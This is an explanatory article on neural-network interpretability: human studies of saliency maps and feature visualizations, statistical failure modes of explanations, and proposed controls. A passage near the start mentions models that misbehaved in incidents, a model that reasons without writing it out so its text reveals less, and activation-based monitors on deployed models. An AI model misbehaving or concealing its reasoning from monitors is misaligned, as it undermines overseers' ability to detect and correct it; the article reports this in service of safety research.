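Graphs of single prompts were a step towards describing how a model's features affect each other on every prompt. One obstacle is that features share limited space, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. A diagram of a model's largest weights would therefore include many connections that do nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied such weights in a one-layer transformer because researchers had not yet been able to identify them with confidence in any trained transformer.

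In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models over the past year. It now favours work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the quality of the graphs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less. The company also needs to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

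Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models are now based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. A language model writes a description of an activation, a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. A paragraph of English is much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

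## What people learn from the pictures

A picture, like an explanation in plain English, can seem clear and still teach people nothing true about the model. Researchers who test explanations on people measure three different outcomes, and often take one as evidence of another. The first is whether viewers are satisfied with a picture, or trust the model more after seeing it. The second is whether they can predict what the model will do with a new input. The third is whether they notice a fault, which may be a single wrong answer or a tendency to rely on the wrong cue. A doctor might like a heatmap that outlines the lungs, but be no better at predicting the model's next answer and never notice that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

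### Guessing how a unit will respond

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates single units of Inception-V1, the 2014 classifier that Geirhos and colleagues also used. Participants saw images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The ten people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as readers of publications often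 do, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

People clearly learned something about the units from the synthetic images. But the two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the activation range, so nobody had to judge a moderate response, where an image of what activates a unit most helps least. Real photographs used as explanations may also have had an unfair advantage over synthetic images, because they look more like the photographs in the questions.

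Photographs of dogs can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face, and synthetic images are supposed to do better. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do, with 323 online participants. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covered in a different place, and were asked which copy activated the unit more.

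Participants chose correctly 60% of the time with no reference images, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess. They chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture. Any kind of picture therefore raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and synthetic images had no special advantage. The researchers chose the patch positions that changed the activation most and least, so less extreme changes would probably be harder to predict.

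### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants to test saliency maps in a similar way. About 240 people per task passed the screening. Each studied five images with the classifier's answers, and most also saw a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated this procedure twice more. Leaving out the maps matters because participants could otherwise work out the answer from a map without learning the rule behind it.

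The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference, and bold marks a statistically significant improvement. The last row is a control whose maps were computed from the image without using the classifier.

| Map seen while learning | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
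|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier had learned from biased photographs to judge by the background, such as snow. In the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. A map that highlights the snow reveals nearly the whole rule, which is easy to apply to a new photograph. The plain gradient helped little here but was among the best methods for leaves, which lay people can hardly tell apart without help.

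No map helped participants with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a saliency map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the maps for both foxes mark the ears, the viewer still doesn't know which fox the classifier associates with pointed ears and which with broad ones. Rudin's husky and flute maps have the same problem, which this study measured in people. The maps were less useful when the regions they marked looked alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation. However, the comparison covers only three tasks, and the fox task may have been hard for other reasons. Participants saw the classifier get half of the foxes wrong, and its mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

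Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test. They found no positive relation, and possibly a weak negative one, so a developer can't substitute a good deletion score for testing people. The result doesn't mean that people learn more from unfaithful maps, because the deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, and a faithful map can be too intricate for a viewer to turn into a rule.

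### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

The husky experiment suggests that maps can expose a bad cue, but the cue was visible in the photographs, and participants practised predicting the output of the classifier that used it. An engineer checking a new model may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model.

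The researchers planted a meaningless cue in the training images, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on it. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of them were warned about possible false cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user has chosen. The table gives the median ratings.

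| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the TCAV group rejected it with one. People who saw the maps rated the faulty model one point lower than people who saw only predictions, so the maps helped a little. But a median rating of 3 is too high to keep a faulty model out of a hospital. One-point differences may also mean little, because participants who got a warning and no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound one.

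Measurements of the maps help explain why a warning was not enough for the SmoothGrad group. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.76 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for the model that ignored it. The gap was wider for X-rays of hands, at 0.66 and 0.53. Someone who suspects the tag will see it highlighted whether or not the model relies on it, while someone who looks only at untagged photographs will never see it highlighted.

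TCAV avoids the second problem only if the user already thinks to test the tag as a concept. It also helped in SHIFT that the person choosing which features to switch off already knew the false cue. Both results support using explanations to check a suspicion, but they give much less reason to expect that an auditor browsing maps will find an unknown fault.

### What a rating leaves out

Asking people what they think of a picture is much easier than testing what they learn from it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (March 2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from 1 to 5. The images were pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) or small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The maps came from a normally trained network, one trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input, and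 a version of the resistant network that also smooths its activations.

Students clearly preferred the maps from the smoothed network. They gave these maps an average score of 3.33 for whether the explanation was sufficient to understand the decision, compared with 2.08 for the normal network's maps. The average scores for whether they trusted the classification were 3.14 and 2.02. Students praised the smoothed network's maps for highlighting important features without much noise, and one wrote that the map "better matches the object".

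The smoothed network was less accurate than the normal one. It classified 80.3% of clothing images correctly, compared with 89.9%, and 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90.9%. The students therefore put more trust in a network that makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. It resists deliberate attacks far better, which may be a good reason to trust it, but the students could not see that from a map. Its maps were also only slightly more faithful. When the researchers tested this by removing the highest-scoring pixels, the plain gradient scored 0.23 for the smoothed network and 0.22 for the normal one on clothing, and 0.24 and 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

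The ratings in this study show that people prefer tidy maps that follow the outline of the object. Guided backpropagation produces such maps even from a network with random weights. The ratings can't show whether the students understood either network, because nobody had to predict an answer or find a fault.

Low ratings are just as hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists criticised a muscle-disease model's saliency maps as too broad and often off target. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. The model may have relied on the wrong areas of the images, or it may have relied on the right ones and been misrepresented by the maps. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest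 average score of the techniques they tried. One objected that a map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". The map does lack that information, so the complaint is useful to a designer.

### Doctors with and without the maps

To find out whether a heatmap improves medical decisions, researchers have to compare doctors who see only the AI's diagnosis with doctors who also see the heatmap. Many studies don't make this comparison. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors read each X-ray first without AI and then with an AI heatmap. Doctors who did better the second time may have been helped only by learning that the software had detected something.

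Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, made the right comparison, between people who saw only an AI's predictions and people who also saw explanations. They asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose 18 photographs of faces, each showing one of five genetic syndromes or none, first without help and then with the AI's probabilities. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw saliency maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about one in three.

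When the AI was right, the geneticists who saw only its probabilities gained a net 19.0 correct diagnoses per 100, and those who also saw maps gained 14.6. When it was wrong, the first group lost 21.3 and the second lost 20.5, so the maps gave almost no protection against a wrong verdict. The maps did seem to affect confidence in a sensible way. On a five-point scale, confidence rose more with maps than without them when the AI was right (0.41 versus 0.30) and fell more when it was wrong (0.15 versus 0.06). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, and the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the maps.

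Other experiments have found a benefit. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites one by Senoner and colleagues, in which saliency masks made experts more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The masks helped experts catch individual errors, which is the best evidence that these pictures can improve decisions.

A map can help users without being faithful, as the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary classifier did. If a map marks a shadow on a lung, a radiologist can examine the shadow and judge the diagnosis, whether or not the network used that region. A genetic syndrome can affect the whole face, so a highlighted nose gives a geneticist little to check. This may also partly explain the different results.

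The benefit also depends on the viewer and the type of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. It also describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the X-ray in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. That result doesn't show that either type is better than a verdict with no explanation.

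Doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they learn from it. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave their best ratings to a box around the finding combined with a written report. Half of the physicians trusted false AI diagnoses. Clinicians can also follow advice they say they doubt, as they did in a 2021 study of AI advice by Gaube and colleagues. Explanations without pictures can mislead too. When *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases, high AI confidence scores increased their trust but made their diagnoses less accurate.

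### Viewers of newer models

Most of the prediction and fault-finding experiments used convolutional classifiers designed in 2014 or 2015, and their exact percentages apply only to those networks and tasks. Viewers' preference for tidy maps and tendency to accept a confident verdict are more likely to carry over to other networks, because these habits don't depend on the architecture.

Studies of newer methods don't always test what viewers learn about the model. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) examines heatmaps for models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. A heatmap for the word "sheep" may highlight a dog, because the model represents the two words by overlapping lists of numbers. The researchers removed the overlap before drawing the map, then asked 200 people which of two objects, if either, each map was for. The corrected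 maps improved people's accuracy, confidence and trust.

These participants became better at reading the heatmaps, but that doesn't show they could predict what the model would do. CLIP still uses the overlapping numbers when it scores an image, so a highlighted dog may correctly show part of what raises the score for "sheep", and a tidier map could hide that. In deletion and insertion tests, the corrected maps did about as well as the originals or better, so there was no sign of such a loss. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also tested recognition. Its 58 participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five candidate concepts, and were right 72% of the time with the new method, compared with 58% and 34% for two older ones. They didn't have to say what the classifier would do if that part changed.

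Anthropic's May 2026 test of feature pages is the closest parallel to Borowski's task for the internal features of language models, but it used a language model instead of a human viewer. A person might do better or worse, but the model's poor score is a good reason to run the test on people before relying on such pages in an audit.

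## Why partial views fail and when they are acceptable

Even a careful viewer can reach a false conclusion if the picture, or the claim attached to it, is faulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts such faults into four types. It argues that an explanation of a neural network is a statistical estimate and needs the same checks as estimates in other sciences, including a test on a case where there is nothing to explain.

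### The salmon and the random BERT

The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it how those people felt. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The error came from testing many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone gives about 500 positive results.

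The 2025 paper describes a similar test on a BERT with random weights. The test ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also did better than guessing, although this BERT had learned nothing about sentiment.

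The researchers expect a standard correction for multiple tests to remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers still pass on some information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "terrible" predicts a negative review however the network encodes it. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network works out sentiment.

In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Beating guessing is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, though these results don't prove that it learned nothing. For parts of speech, probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe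 explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers clearly exceeded that level.

### Four types of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the quality of an explanation e by how well it answers questions about the network. A question q might be what the network would output if someone set one unit to zero. The risk of the explanation is

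L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Estimation error means that the researcher used too few questions, inputs or training runs, so a repeat could produce a different explanation. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high risk. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk. In a mismatch, the risk may be low, but the researcher has measured something other than what the claim is about.

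One of the two sources of non-identifiability is what the paper calls underspecification, where the data fit several explanations. Suppose two units have activations of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on three texts, and the network outputs 2, 4 and 6. The output could be twice the first unit, twice the second or the sum of both. For a new text with activations of (1, 3), these explanations predict 2, 6 and 4 respectively. Collecting more texts on which the units agree would not help. Allowing only explanations that use a single unit would still leave two candidates, and would rule out the sum, which may be correct.

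The other source is overdetermination, where the network has several routes to the same output and each is sufficient. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A diagram containing only A reproduces every output, as does a diagram containing only B. The two diagrams are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help, but intervening on the network does. If X is 0 and A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 but the diagram with only B still predicts 0, which rules that diagram out. Setting B to 1 rules out the diagram with only A in the same way. The researchers concede that they knew which intervention to try, and that finding the right ones in a large network is an unsolved problem.

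### The cases compared

The table applies the four types to the main cases, going further than the paper does. For cases that fit more than one type, it lists the most important one.

| Picture | What went wrong | Type | Test that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation map | It partly redraws the image, but looks like evidence for a label | Mismatch | Random weights |
| Integrated gradients map | One score fits functions that respond in opposite ways | Non-identifiability | Functions with known behaviour |
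| Attention heatmap | A large weight need not have a large effect | Mismatch | Hiding patches, changing weights |
| Synthetic image | Very different units can have the same image | Non-identifiability | Functions with known maxima |
| Top-activating examples | One dataset suggests a meaning that fails in others | Non-identifiability | Other datasets |
| Autoencoder feature page | A readable label looks like something the network learned | Mismatch | Random weights |
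| t-SNE map | A flat page can't preserve all the distances | Misspecification | Points with known distances |
| PCA map of training | A smooth curve looks like a simple route | Mismatch | Random walk |
| Attribution graph | The replacement model leaves out or skips steps | Misspecification | Changing the original model, a network with known steps |

Estimation error is not the main problem in any row. When it does occur, as when two training runs of an autoencoder produce different dictionaries, more data or more runs can help. But a larger collection of X-rays would only give a more precise estimate of how weakly attention weights relate to effects.

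*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents non-identifiability as the common cause of these failures, but the table only partly supports this. An attention weight has one correct value for a given model and input, and the error comes from treating that value as a measure of effect. The paper similarly notes that when an experiment changes one component, the effect of the change is well defined, but the claim that the mechanism is located in that component may not be. When only the claim is at fault, rewording it can fix the problem, which is much easier than inventing a better method.

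The cases also differ in which test would have revealed the problem. Guided backpropagation failed the random-weights test, but an attention heatmap would probably pass it, because attention weights depend on learned queries and keys and would change. Guided backpropagation did well when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions it marked, so a picture that passes one kind of test can still fail badly on another.

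### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's remedy is to stop explaining opaque models after the fact, at least for high-stakes decisions. Any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell when.

This argument applies to models that imitate another model, but not to most partial views. A gradient isn't meant to reproduce the model's outputs, so it can be exactly right about the one thing it measures. Rudin's separate objection to saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them, as with the nearly identical maps for "husky" and "flute". This omission matters more for some questions than for others. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a hospital's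 tag can learn something useful from a saliency map without knowing how the classifier uses the tag.

Rudin prefers models that are interpretable by design. One example predicts rearrest with three rules about age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. For photographs, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has learned to treat as typical. The network bases its label on a weighted sum of these similarities. It can show that a bird's throat resembles that of a particular sparrow, and this resemblance contributes to the score.

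These networks also display heatmaps to mark which part of the bird matched. Ordinary convolutional layers still compute the similarity, so the heatmap doesn't show whether the throats matched in colour or in texture. The picture is still a partial view, even though the final step is readable.

Critics doubt that interpretable models are always available. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that they can't adequately handle many real problems. *Stop comparing spells*, which is closer to Rudin's side, gives a hypothetical example of a readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. It suggests that such gaps often reflect too little investment in readable models. That may be so, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two now, and no one has a short set of rules that can replace a large language model.

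Even a readable model may need a computed explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) holds that such models don't need tools like SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input). *No silver bullet* replies that the reasons a person reads off a decision tree can include many irrelevant conditions. Suppose a tree approves an application if x1 or x2 is 1, and checks x1 first. For an applicant with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the path through the tree is "x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, so approve". The condition on x1 is irrelevant, because x2 = 1 is enough for approval.

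### False descriptions that still explain

Scientists often explain things with descriptions they know to be false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when this is acceptable and compares two cases. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never interact. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and physicists can confirm this by adding correction terms, which are tiny. A Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This simplified the calculation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, so the assumption had to be dropped. Both descriptions are false, but only the Dutch one distorted something that affected the answer.

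On this view, a picture may omit or distort whatever makes no difference to the question it is meant to answer. According to Sullivan, Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME already do this, because they simplify, flag the inputs that made a difference and focus on one causal pattern. Sullivan objects that this describes what the methods are meant to do, and that someone still has to test whether they do it.

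Sullivan adapts one possible test, elimination, from the philosopher Strevens. If an explanation treats some inputs as irrelevant, removing any or all of them should not change the decision. The blank gradient map of min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) fails because it marks both inputs as irrelevant, yet removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A map that marks every input as relevant passes automatically, so an explanation must also include as few inputs as possible. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test. The insertion test for saliency maps is similar, but its result depends on what replaces the missing inputs.

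A weaker test requires only that an imitating model agree with the original with some minimum probability. Sullivan doubts that even 80% is enough to support a claim about what caused a decision, and concludes that LIME and SHAP are at risk of failing as idealisations. The audience also matters. The gas law works partly because physicists know where it is inaccurate, while few people who look at a heatmap know its limits.

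*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations are justified in science if researchers state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest. If a map of a diagnostic model highlights an unexpected region, a biologist can look for a mechanism there, and the experiment may expose a false lead, but a patient whose diagnosis rests on the same map does not have that check. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random scores, though Bilodeau's theorem implies that a user who has only the map may be unable to tell whether the method meets this standard.

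A model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its heatmap is accurate. Oh points out that human experts often reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and that we trust those experts anyway. But an expert's good record is a reason to trust their decisions, not the reasons they reconstruct.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, also require explanations to be testable to support scientific understanding. In one of their examples, which needs no picture of the network, particle physicists gave a network certain physical quantities explicitly, and its performance hardly improved. When they removed the information about such quantities from the data, performance collapsed. The network had evidently been extracting this information by itself, although the experiment doesn't show how.

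Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computation it learned, and that researchers should try to recover it. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's. The transcoder that replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table fails this standard, although its outputs were right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for, so they partly agree with Sullivan.

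### A husky heatmap and an acronym graph

Colin and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps for huskies and wolves are a fairly good example of acceptable simplification. The question was whether the classifier judged by the animal or the background. The maps marked the snow but omitted what the network did with it, which hardly matters for that question. An engineer could apply the elimination test by replacing the animal with something neutral and checking that the label stays the same. The same kind of map was not acceptable for the two kinds of fox, because viewers needed to know what the network did with the marked region.

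The graph for the acronym "DAG" is harder to judge. Ameisen and colleagues' experiments broadly support its account of which words supplied which letters, but they tested only the parts that the researchers had drawn. Elimination would remove everything they left out and check whether the model still wrote "DAG". It probably wouldn't, because the researchers say that their diagrams omit features that are necessary but dull. That can be reasonable, just as an account of a house fire needn't mention oxygen, but readers should know that the parts shown aren't enough by themselves to produce the acronym. The graph also can't explain why the model attended to those words.

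Testing explanatory faithfulness only on the original prompt gives a misleadingly good result, because the error terms guarantee a match there. Perturbation tests are more informative, and in those the replacement model's errors grew over successive layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

### Five controls and their limits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, so a researcher who is only looking for ideas can use any picture that helps. The controls below apply once someone presents the picture as evidence.

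Researchers should state their question before making the picture, in a form that an experiment could answer. "Would the label change if the snow were removed?" is such a question, but "What is the network looking at?" is too vague. Stating the question makes it easier to see when the picture doesn't answer it. The question may still not be worth asking, and a researcher can choose one that favours a preferred explanation, but readers can see that choice and object to it.

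Comparing the picture with pictures from random networks shows whether it depends on training. The researcher gives each picture a score, such as a probe's accuracy or the readability of a label. If n of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised copies, a trained network that scores better than all of them gets a p-value of 1/21, about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, each of which tests something different. None of these comparisons can detect a picture that depends on training but that viewers misinterpret. Random dots will pass a test that only checks whether the picture changes.

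Researchers can test whether a part matters to the output by intervening on it. They should change the part that the picture marks and, as a control, a part of similar size that it doesn't mark. If the output stays the same, the part may still matter, because another route can compensate for the change. Kamath and colleagues suspected that the later attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku did this. A change in the output can also mislead, because an unnatural replacement, such as a patch far darker than anything in a real scan, can do damage of its own. Even a clean result doesn't confirm a component's label. Suppressing a feature called "harmful request" may stop a refusal even if the feature responds to something broader.

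New data are most useful when rival explanations predict different results for them, as with the activations of (1, 3). For example, ten thousand more Quora questions would reveal less about BERT's neuron 221 than a few pages of a novel. Testing on new data can't separate explanations that agree on every input, such as a two-step calculation and a lookup table that gives the same answers. It also misses failures on kinds of input that nobody thought to include.

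A picture of part of a network should come with a statement of what it omits. For a heatmap, the statement should cover the maps for other labels, the signs of the scores and the choice of baseline. A two-dimensional map needs a measure of distortion, and an attribution graph needs the share of influence that comes from error terms and pruned nodes. Such a statement covers only the omissions that its maker knows about. For example, a completeness score can't reveal that a step exists only in the replacement model, because the score counts that step as part of the explanation. The people who rely on the picture may also never see the statement. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) attributes misleading explanations to organisational priorities and human biases as well as to technical limits and deliberate deceit.
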